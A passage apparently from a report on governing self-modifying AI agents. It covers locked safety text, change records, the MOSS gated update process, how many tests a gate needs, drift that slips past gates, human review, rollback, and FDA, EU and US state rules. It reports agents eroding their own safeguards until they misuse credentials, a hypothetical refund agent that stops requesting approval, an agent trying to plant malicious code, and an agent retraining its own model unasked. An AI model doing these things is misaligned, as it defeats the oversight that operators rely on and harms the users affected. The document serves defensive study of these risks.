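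An agent can't improve text it can't change, so an operator might lock only the text that matters most for safety. Liu and Long (2026) tested this in *Masked Erosion* on an agent whose notes contained login details for several apps, some of them belonging to other users. The agent's instructions included four overlapping safeguards against logging in as the wrong person. The researchers repeatedly proposed deleting a safeguard and used various gates to accept or reject each proposal. When they reset the safety text after every edit, which amounts to making it read-only, the overlapping protection survived.

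Even when the safety rules are locked, other changes can affect how the model applies them. In another test, So and colleagues ran GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts, three times. GEPA kept every safety rule word for word, but two of the three resulting agents misused credentials when they ran on a weaker model. Presumably, edits elsewhere in the instructions had weakened the rules' effect.

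Memory is the hardest layer to lock, because an agent that can't write to its memory can't learn from its work. The company with the refund agent could instead enforce the approval rule in the payment system, where the agent can't change it. The system would then reject any large refund without a manager's code, even if the agent had rewritten its tool and filled its memory with bad advice.

### A record of every changed part

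*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests keeping an agent's skills in a version-control system, which records when each skill was added, edited or deleted and which human or agent did it. The same method works for instructions, tools and code. For weights, the record can hold a hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents that changes with almost any change to the file. A hash shows that the weights have changed, but not what the change does. If the company's dashboard had displayed a hash of the whole agent instead of a version number, it would have shown during the week that the agent was no longer Monday's version.

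A good record also contains the reason for each change. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a system that automatically improves agents' scaffolds. The system records each accepted edit with a list of the tasks it should fix and the version to restore if it goes wrong, and it archives rejected edits with the reasons for rejection. In one experiment, the share of predicted fixes that came true dropped from 80% to zero in four rounds, an early sign that the system's usual kind of edit had stopped working. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) proposes also recording which test cases the operator used and which version of the evaluator scored them.

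Storing every version of a self-modifying system costs little, but the record is useful only if someone can restore and test those versions. Suppose a fault appears after 1,000 recorded changes. Without the record, the operator would have to guess which change caused it. With the record, the operator can test version 500 to learn which half of the changes contains the fault, then test the middle of that half to narrow it to 250. About ten tests in total are enough to find the exact change.

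A record does not prevent anything, and an accurate entry can still mislead. "Replaced slow refund script," for example, would have truthfully described Thursday's edit. The agent must also not be able to alter the record, or it may be corrupted as Eurisko's list of discoverers was. The record should also note what information the agent had when it made each change, so that faults like those in the skills experiments can be traced.

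### MOSS, a gated process for source code

In *MOSS*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe one of the fullest examples of a gated process, in a system that rewrites the source code of agents in everyday use. They tried the system on OpenClaw, the personal assistant whose self-description file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it.

MOSS starts from failures. A regular scan of recent conversations picks out passages where the agent did badly, and a user can flag others. By default, MOSS closes a batch at eight passages. It scores the original conversations on a fixed set of points to get a baseline, then works through seven stages:

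1. Locate: find where in the code the failures come from.
2. Plan: decide which files to change and what to leave alone.
3. Plan review: approve the plan, or reject it as misdirected or too narrow.
4. Implement: write the code.
5. Code review: compare the code with the plan, and approve or reject it.
6. Task evaluation: score the new version on the batch.
7. Verdict: accept the new version, try again, or conclude that no change to the code would help.

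A separate coding program does the work at each stage, but MOSS sets the order of the stages and decides when to stop. Between stages 5 and 6, it builds the new version and runs it several times on each task in isolated copies, without the user's data. This can reveal faults that appear only when the program runs, such as two parts acting in the wrong order. If the verdict is favourable, the agent tells the user that an update is ready, and MOSS installs it only after the user agrees.

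In the trial, the agent had been giving incomplete answers on four office tasks, such as listing which support tickets had missed their deadlines. MOSS added 177 lines of code across three files. The agent's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.61, still below the passing score of 0.75, though one task reached 0.90. MOSS had designed the repair using these same four tasks, so the result is weak evidence about other tasks.

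Passing the stages is even weaker evidence about safety, because they test whether a change fixes the batch and include no separate safety test. If the refund agent's batch had consisted of complaints about slow refunds, a version that paid immediately would have done very well. The repair in the trial included a new check that blocks certain commands before the agent runs them. This was a sensible addition, but a system that can add such a check to the code can also remove one.

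The scores came from 12 runs, three of each task. Even if all 12 had been independent and a certain fault had appeared in none of them, the fault could still occur in up to 22% of cases.

### How many tests a gate needs

If a version fails in a share p of cases, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough tests to bring this chance down to 5%:

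n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

About 300 tests without a failure bound the failure rate below 1%, and about 3,000 bound it below 0.1%. Lonkar uses the exact form of this bound in simulations where none of 3,000 runs failed.

Suppose each test takes ten seconds and the company has 50 machines. Then 3,000 tests take 3,000 × 10 / 50 = 600 seconds, or ten minutes, so the gate can check at most six changes an hour, or 144 a day. If an agent proposes 200 changes a day, the backlog grows by 56 a day, even though no person is involved. The company could rent 20 more machines or test two changes together, but if a pair fails, it has to find out which change was responsible.

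Real tests are also noisy. *VERSE* (2026) describes a self-improving system in which half of all changes in test results disappeared on a rerun. Counting only the changes that reproduced, the system's submitted edits fixed 148 tasks and broke 134. A gate that ran each task once would often have counted chance results as improvements.

The harmful changes that a gate misses add up, as in the earlier example of an automated checker. If 1% of proposed changes are harmful and the gate catches 90% of those, it lets through harmful changes in 0.1% of proposals. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one harmful change gets through in 100 proposals is 1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%, compared with 63% without a gate. Over 1,000 proposals, which an agent making 200 a day reaches in five days, the chance with the gate rises to 63%.

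*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) examines the general case of a gate that accepts or rejects each change a system makes to itself. If the changes continue indefinitely, the gate has a chance of never accepting an unsafe one only if its false acceptance rates for successive changes add up to a finite total. The gate therefore has to get stricter over time, and the paper argues that under broad conditions it will eventually stop accepting improvements too.

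One way to get stricter is to treat the total risk as a budget. Lonkar gives the jth change a share of

α_j = 6α / (π² j²),

where α is the total risk the operator will accept. These shares add up to α however many changes there are. With α at 5%, the first change gets 3% and the hundredth only 0.0003%. This sounds ruinous, but the number of tests grows slowly. To rule out a failure rate of 0.1% or more, the first change needs about 3,500 tests without a failure, the hundredth 12,700 and the thousandth 17,300. On 50 machines, the last of these takes about an hour. *SGM* (2025), which develops a statistical version of the Gödel machine, agrees that a gate with growing evidence can escape the usual limits, but warns that an operator who restarts the budget loses the original guarantee. A company that allowed itself a fresh 5% every quarter could have a risk of nearly 19% over a year.

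All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use and that the agent has not already adapted to them, as Ofria's digital organisms did to his fixed test. Lonkar therefore requires freezing each candidate before drawing new test cases for it. *HarnessEvolve* also checks for edits that copy failed questions and their correct answers into the agent's files. New cases probably require the most resources, because somebody has to write or collect them.

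The scorer can also be wrong. In Lonkar's simulation, an automated scorer overrated every candidate by 0.25 on the main measure. A gate that used these scores without correction accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 series of ten candidates. A gate that measured the scorer's error against a more reliable procedure accepted no harmful candidates, but with 5,000 tests and 5,000 comparison cases per candidate, it also rejected about a third of the good ones. If the reliable procedure is a person who takes a minute per case, 5,000 cases would take 83 hours per candidate. The simulation involved no real agent, so it shows only that the statistics work when their assumptions hold.

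### Why drift passes a gate

Many gates compare a new version only with the one it would replace. Suppose the refund agent asks for approval on 99% of large refunds, and its gate rejects any change that lowers this rate by more than one percentage point. If each change lowers the rate by half a point, every change passes, and after 20 changes the agent asks for approval only 89% of the time.

A gate that compared each candidate with Monday's version and allowed a total loss of two points would reject the fifth change. The accumulated loss is also easier to measure than the loss from a single change. With 1,000 tests on each version, a half-point drop could easily be chance, but a ten-point drop is unmistakable.

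In *HarnessX*, an automated system added a reminder to the instructions of a simulated telecom customer service agent in each of five consecutive rounds. The agent's compliance with the rules rose from 89.5% to 100%, then slipped to 94.7% as the reminders began to conflict. An automated critic flagged that all five edits were of the same kind, but approved a sixth because the earlier ones had worked well. Compliance then fell to 80.7%. Within a few rounds, the system found the cause and replaced the reminders.

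The gate was supposed to reject any edit that broke even one previously solved task, but it counted a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeded. An agent whose success rate on a task falls to 60% will still pass such a test 84% of the time. *HarnessX* acknowledges that losses below the threshold can build up unnoticed under any gate that judges one edit at a time.

Comparing the agent with its original version would not have caught the slip either, because 94.7% is still better than the original's 89.5%. To catch it before the sixth edit, the gate would also have had to compare the agent with its best earlier version.

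An original version can also become a poor standard. If the company changes its refund policy, Monday's agent follows the wrong policy. Lonkar lets the operator replace the reference version, but only after testing the new reference against the old one, and adds up the losses permitted at each replacement. If each candidate may be two points worse than the current reference, and the operator has replaced the reference three times with a permitted loss of one point each time, the agent can be at most five points worse than the original. This limit applies only to behaviour the operator decided in advance to measure.

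Behaviour that nobody measures can get worse while every test result improves. Code that AI repeatedly revises, for example, can pass its own tests after each revision while becoming less secure. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026), which describes a codebase that AI continually extends, cites a 2025 study by Shukla and colleagues in which repeated AI revisions raised the number of security vulnerabilities per code sample from 2.1 to 6.2.

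Comparison with the original may also miss the loss of a redundant safeguard. So and colleagues found that when several safeguards prevent the same harm, removing one makes almost no difference to behaviour, so a test of behaviour can't detect the loss. One of their gates accepted three safeguard deletions in a row without detecting new harm. The resulting agent misused credentials in only 2.5% of runs, but a weaker model given the same instructions did so in 57.5%.

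More testing sometimes made agents more likely to lose a safeguard. In a simulated operations service, one safeguard required the agent to ask an entry's owner before deleting it, which somewhat reduced its success on tasks. All six agents kept the safeguard when the gates used 20 tasks, but all six lost it when the gates used 40. The gates tested for improvement, and removing the safeguard did raise the agents' scores, which the larger test was better at confirming.

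To preserve overlapping safeguards, So and colleagues had a gate switch off each remaining safeguard in turn and check that the others still prevented harm. Testing four safeguards 30 times each adds 120 runs per change. In most of the experiments, the researchers themselves proposed a deletion every round, so the results show which deletions the gates would stop, not how often an agent would propose one.

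### Automated review and human approval

A person or an automated reviewer has to decide whether each change passes the gate. An automated reviewer can run all night and apply the same standard to the thousandth change as to the first. A person reviewing 200 changes a day, at three minutes each, would need ten hours.

A second automated reviewer adds less protection if it tends to miss the same harmful changes as the first. If two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful changes and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot, about 5% get past both. Reviewers that use the same model are likely to share many blind spots. MOSS lets an operator use different companies' coding programs for different stages, so one program can review code that another wrote. This is a sensible precaution, although models from different companies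 often learn from similar data and so may still make the same mistakes.

People have different blind spots, and they know things that no test covers. A manager who read that part of the code would see at once that the refund tool no longer asked for approval. An AI incident from the summer of 2026 also gives some support to human review. An agent in a cybersecurity test tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, but its human maintainer recognised the attempt and refused, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026).

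A person who receives 200 approval requests a day will soon approve most of them unread. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers handled the extra work largely by approving more changes without comment. MOSS asks for approval in an ordinary conversation with the agent. The user can inspect the plan, the code and the test results, but many users could not judge 177 lines of code.

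The published experiments provide almost no evidence of how well human approval works. In the trial of MOSS, the software gave the user's consent automatically so that the test could finish. *HarnessX* has an option that requires a person to approve risky edits, but the automated experiments never used it.

An operator can check whether approval has become a formality by planting changes known to be harmful and counting how many the reviewers stop. Without such a count, the 90% in the earlier calculation is only a guess. So and colleagues tested automated gates this way by proposing edits that deleted safeguards. In the credential tests, a gate that accepted any higher score let through 48% of the deletions, while one that required a statistically significant improvement let through 4%. The strict gate also rejected most useful changes. It accepted an edit that raised the true success rate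 by 7.5 percentage points only 8% of the time.

Software should probably test every change, and people should review only the riskiest ones and a random sample of the rest. To avoid misjudging an edit like Thursday's repair, the operator should sort changes by what the edited file can do and ignore the agent's description of the edit.

### Limited release

Once a change has passed the gate, the operator can try it on a small share of real work, which engineers call a canary release. This tests every layer at once, because real customers use the whole agent. Lonkar would limit the new version's tools, data and number of customers, and would name in advance the results that end the trial and the person who can stop it.

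Suppose the company handles 10,000 requests a day and sends 5% of them to the new version. If the new version mishandles one request in 100, it affects five customers a day instead of 100. But at 500 requests a day, collecting 3,000 cases takes six days, so a company that tried one change at a time could adopt only about 60 a year.

Lonkar says the agent must not change itself during the trial, because the operator would then be watching a different version from the one that passed the gate. An agent that learns after every conversation would have to save its new memories for a later candidate, losing much of the benefit of fast learning.

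A canary release will miss faults that are rare, take longer than the trial to appear, or affect only customers outside the sample. For an agent that can move money, even a few failures may be too many. Lonkar suggests that such agents may be better tested in shadow mode, in which the new version receives real requests but the company doesn't carry out its decisions. The company can compare these decisions with the old version's, but it can't see how customers would have reacted to the new ones.

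Some agents cannot use a canary release, which tries an update on a small share of the work first. Cai and colleagues decided against one for MOSS because a personal assistant is a single program tied to one user's conversations, memory and passwords. Running two versions side by side would mean splitting or copying all of these, so the user who approves an update gets it all at once.

### Monitoring and warning levels

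Monitoring is the only measure here that can catch a change nobody knew about. The simplest method is to give the agent the same set of tasks at regular intervals and compare the results with those of the tested version, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends. The operator can also monitor the agent's real work. For the refund agent, the most useful figure would be the share of large refunds with a manager's approval on file, which would have dropped to zero on Friday. The operator would take this figure from the payment system rather than from the agent's own reports.

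Someone had to think of that figure beforehand, and monitoring detects harm only after it has begun. It also raises false alarms. A daily check with a 5% chance of a false alarm has a 79% chance of raising at least one in 30 days, and staff who have investigated several may ignore the next. Lonkar therefore recommends statistical methods designed for repeated checks, or fixed limits such as a maximum number of unapproved refunds. When the operator finds a real failure, they can turn it into a test for later changes. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) adds such a test only when a second piece of evidence confirms the failure, so that one mistaken alarm does not become a permanent test.

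Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, at the Institute for Security and Technology, propose a warning system for AI in general, modelled on the way intelligence agencies watch for signs of an attack. They list seven indicators:

- scheming, or covertly pursuing a different goal
- manipulation of people or other AI systems
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- goal misgeneralisation, meaning competent pursuit of a goal that matched the intended one only in training
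- model and behaviour drift.

Signs of drift include unlogged changes to a model and unexpected changes in its weights. An operator could detect both by regularly comparing hashes with the change record.

The institute also defines five warning levels above a baseline:

| Level | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indicators in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
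| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across deployments, or two or more indicators in one system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Controls compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

The February 2026 report took no position on the current level. In August, the institute placed three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, including the breach of Hugging Face, at Level 2. In all three, there was no real-time monitoring, some safety filters were switched off, and the models could reach the internet, though none was a case of self-modification.

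The levels leave much to judgement, and it is unclear how many signs each one requires. The institute found three indicators in the incident with the open-source project, which is a sign of Level 4, but the incident was isolated, which fits Level 2. The scheme also describes the state of AI as a whole, so it gives a company little guidance about its own agent. A company could set its own levels and decide in advance what to do at each, for example stopping all self-modification after one confirmed unapproved refund and switching the agent off after three.

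### Rollback

When monitoring finds a fault, the operator needs an earlier version to restore. After each update, MOSS runs four health checks every five seconds for up to 90 seconds. It keeps the new version if that version passes three times in a row. Otherwise it restores the last version that worked, which it looks up in a separate record so that a faulty update request can't make it restore the wrong one.

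These checks test whether the program is running and responding. They would catch an update that crashed, but not a refund agent that had stopped asking for approval. MOSS also keeps the user's memory and settings unchanged during both updates and rollbacks. This spares users the annoyance of losing them, but if the fault lies in the memory, restoring the code won't remove it, just as restoring the self-description was not enough in Tallam's experiment.

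A full rollback therefore needs a matching copy of every layer. Lonkar would include the versions of outside tools and any steps needed to convert the memory back to its old format, and would have the operator rehearse the procedure. Knight Capital's engineers discovered during an emergency that their older code could not handle current orders. Copies of text and code cost little to store for years, so a company could keep daily copies for two weeks, weekly copies for a year, and the originally tested version permanently. It could then undo a harmful change that stayed hidden for 30 days, though the system would lose some of what it had learned.

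The operator could try to save that learning by removing only the bad change and whatever developed from it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on how to repair what develops from a bad change, or on whether a repaired agent stays repaired once it starts learning again. This lack of evidence is another reason to restore a complete earlier version.

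A rollback cannot undo some actions, such as payments and emails. Lonkar recommends that operators identify these actions before they switch on a new version, and apply stricter controls to them. The refund company could hold every large payment for a day. Customers would wait a little longer, but if an agent went wrong on Friday morning, any large payments it made after that would still be on hold that night.

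## How do laws treat a system that changes after approval?

Most companies can choose whether to adopt the controls in the last section, but makers of medical devices can't, because a regulator has to authorise many of their products before sale, and the authorisation covers the version it reviewed. In the United States, these makers can now get future changes approved along with the product. The European Union has a similar rule for AI in other sensitive uses. State laws on the most powerful American models rely more on disclosure, and California's law lets developers decide how much change they have to report.

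### Approving changes to medical AI in advance

A manufacturer generally needs new authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has offered an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its application, and the FDA reviews them together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again.

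The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which is guidance and not itself binding, recommends that a plan have three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often it will happen, whether software or people will make it, and whether every device will get the same version.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
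3. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the monitor still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. Suppose the original detects 95% of them and the plan allows a loss of two percentage points. If tests show that a retrained version has significantly fewer false alarms and detects at least 93% of emergencies, the manufacturer can release it after updating the labelling and telling users.

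In a second version of the example, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission before it can advertise this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

The FDA wants manufacturers to keep test data away from the people developing the model. It also wants them to compare each new version with both the original and the one before it, which helps catch gradual drift. If a change fails its tests, the manufacturer has to record the failure and leave the change out, unless the manufacturer traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

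The FDA says a significant change outside the plan, or one that breaks the plan's protocol, will "likely" need a new submission. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), in its summary of the guidance the FDA reissued in August 2025, says more firmly that such a change will need one. Changing the plan itself also generally requires a submission. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks having its devices seized.

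The guidance also covers devices that update themselves automatically. The FDA says it will consider plans for them and suggests setting limits on what the updates can do. In late 2024, though, an FDA official said the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, according to Healthcare Dive. Only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had a plan of any kind, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. In *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), the consultancy Innolitics found references to plans in the records of 12 of 86 devices (14%), so they may be becoming more common.

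An agent that chooses its own changes fits the FDA's approach only if its choices are narrow. A manufacturer could plan to retrain a model on new scans from the same kinds of patient and let an agent decide when to do it. The manufacturer could hardly get approval for "any change the agent finds useful", because the FDA recommends that a plan cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

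### Continued learning under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as deciding who gets a loan or a job. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets these requirements. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider does this assessment itself.

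According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the same company will keep using it. The Commission's *Recital 128* page defines this as either a change that may affect the system's compliance, such as a new software architecture, or a change in its intended purpose.

The law makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the time of the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. Under the recital, the provider must also have assessed the change at that time.

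The exception resembles the FDA's plan, but neither provision specifies how much detail the provider has to give. A statement that a loan model will retrain every month on new repayment records, within a stated error rate, seems specific enough, while a statement that an agent will improve itself presumably isn't, since nobody could assess the result beforehand. Many real cases will fall between these. In *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, the law firm Hogan Lovells calls the rules unclear for medical devices that keep learning, which also have to comply with the EU's medical device regulation.

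It is also unclear which changes count as learning. The recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits fine-tuning well. It might also fit an agent that rewrites its own tools, but a regulator could instead treat the rewrite as a change of software architecture, which the recital gives as a reason for a new assessment.

Article 15 of the Act requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, if a loan model rejects everyone from one district, its new training data won't show which of them would have repaid, and the next round of training may confirm the bias. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life. This may be the most useful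 duty for detecting drift, because it applies whether or not anyone has decided that a change was substantial.

Providers of high-risk systems do not have to meet these requirements yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as lending and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Act's bans on certain practices and its duties for new general-purpose models already apply.

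### Modifying a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, can do a wide range of tasks. Its provider must document it and have a copyright policy, and has further duties if the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Many companies fine-tune other developers' models, and the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on when such a company becomes a provider itself.

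The test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes that it does if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

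Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near these thresholds. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model with 27 billion weights on a thousand conversations of a thousand tokens each. This takes

6 × (27 × 10⁹) × 10⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations.

The lower threshold is about 3.3 × 10²² operations, some 200,000 times as many as this fine-tuning takes. Even if the company had to add up all its updates, it could fine-tune the model this way every day for over 500 years before reaching the threshold. The computing power used for a change is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to what the change does, because even a small update can remove a refusal.

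According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only when they exceed the threshold. But Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes a case-by-case assessment in which exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption that the modifier is a provider. On that reading, a modification below the threshold might still make the modifier a provider if its effects are large.

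A company that does become a provider is usually responsible only for its modification. But if the model poses systemic risk, the company takes on all the duties for such models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. The law firm Orrick says in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that any later training by that developer is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model.

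### "Substantially modified" models in state law

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. If the developer and its affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million, it must also summarise in the report its assessments of catastrophic risks, such as the risk that a model evades control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage.

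The law doesn't define "substantially modified", so each large developer decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report, and must describe how it decides in a published safety framework. The developer also assesses risks under its own framework, rather than with tests prescribed by the state. A developer that set a high threshold could change a model many times without reporting it, although anyone can read the framework and criticise the threshold.

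Anthropic and OpenAI have both had triggers of this kind. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in 2025 called for a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The second trigger is a sensible guard against gradual change, but an agent that edits itself daily could change a lot in six months. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around published risk reports. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered updates that brought unexpectedly large gains in capability, and deployment changes that meant an earlier safety report no longer reasonably applied. Triggers based on capability could miss a model that stops refusing harmful requests without becoming more capable.

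SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. These include loss of control of a model and unauthorised modification of its weights, but only if they kill or injure somebody. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that gradually became less willing to refuse harmful requests would not by itself be an incident.

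New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires a framework, transparency reports and incident reports, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the California, New York and Illinois laws "substantially harmonized", so they probably require new reports in similar circumstances.

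Illinois's SB 315 uses the same phrase as California's law and requires reports before the release of new or substantially modified models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Large developers will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours, as Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) explains. The law takes effect in January 2027, but most of large developers' duties begin a year later.

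### What an annual audit can check

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of large frontier developers. An independent auditor must examine each developer's compliance every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

If a system changed every day, an auditor who tested it once a year would see one version out of 365. A harmful change made on a random day would come an average of six months before the next audit. But the Illinois audit covers the developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls, which may stay the same while the model changes. If the developer keeps a good record of changes, the auditor can check whether each one went through the proper process.

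Suppose 18 of the year's 365 changes, or about 5%, did not go through the developer's safety tests. An auditor who picked 30 changes at random would find at least one of the 18 about four times in five. That would be useful, but it would come too late to prevent any harm from the earlier changes. The audit would also miss changes that nobody recorded, and it couldn't show that the tests were adequate.

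### An agent that retrains its model unasked

Most of these rules wouldn't cover the refund agent, because it isn't a medical device, paying refunds isn't one of the AI Act's high-risk uses, and the company that runs it doesn't develop frontier models. Ordinary contract and consumer law would still apply.

Suppose instead that a European bank buys an agent to assess loan applications, after the high-risk duties have begun to apply. The agent uses an open-weights model on the bank's computers. When the bank asks it to fix some errors, the agent fine-tunes and replaces its model without being told to, as the agent in Irregular's experiment did.

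The AI Act places duties on people and organisations, so the agent can't be responsible for the change. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. The bank chose the task and gave the agent access to the weights, so a regulator would probably treat the change as the bank's. But if the seller had designed the agent to retrain itself, the bank could argue that the seller was responsible, and the Act doesn't settle that question.

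Whether the change was foreseen depends on the documents from the first assessment, not on whether a good engineer could have guessed what the agent would do. If the documents don't mention fine-tuning, the exception for continued learning doesn't apply. Even then, the change is substantial only if it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose, and the bank may have to test the new model to find out. If it is substantial, whoever counts as the provider must carry out the new assessment.

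The rules for general-purpose models add little here. The bank's fine-tuning would almost certainly fall below the one-third threshold, so the bank would probably not become the model's provider. The original developer would have no obvious duty to test a version it had never seen.

If a similar agent retrained the model in an American medical device in a way the approved plan didn't cover, the manufacturer would probably have needed a new submission before releasing the model. But the agent would already have released it, so the manufacturer could be breaking the law before it knew about the change.

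A frontier developer in California could have the same problem if its own agent retrained a model the public was using. If the new version counted as substantially modified under the developer's framework, the report would be due by release, when the developer might not know the version existed. SB 53 also doesn't specify whether an agent's unrequested change to the weights is "unauthorized" if the developer had given the agent access to them.
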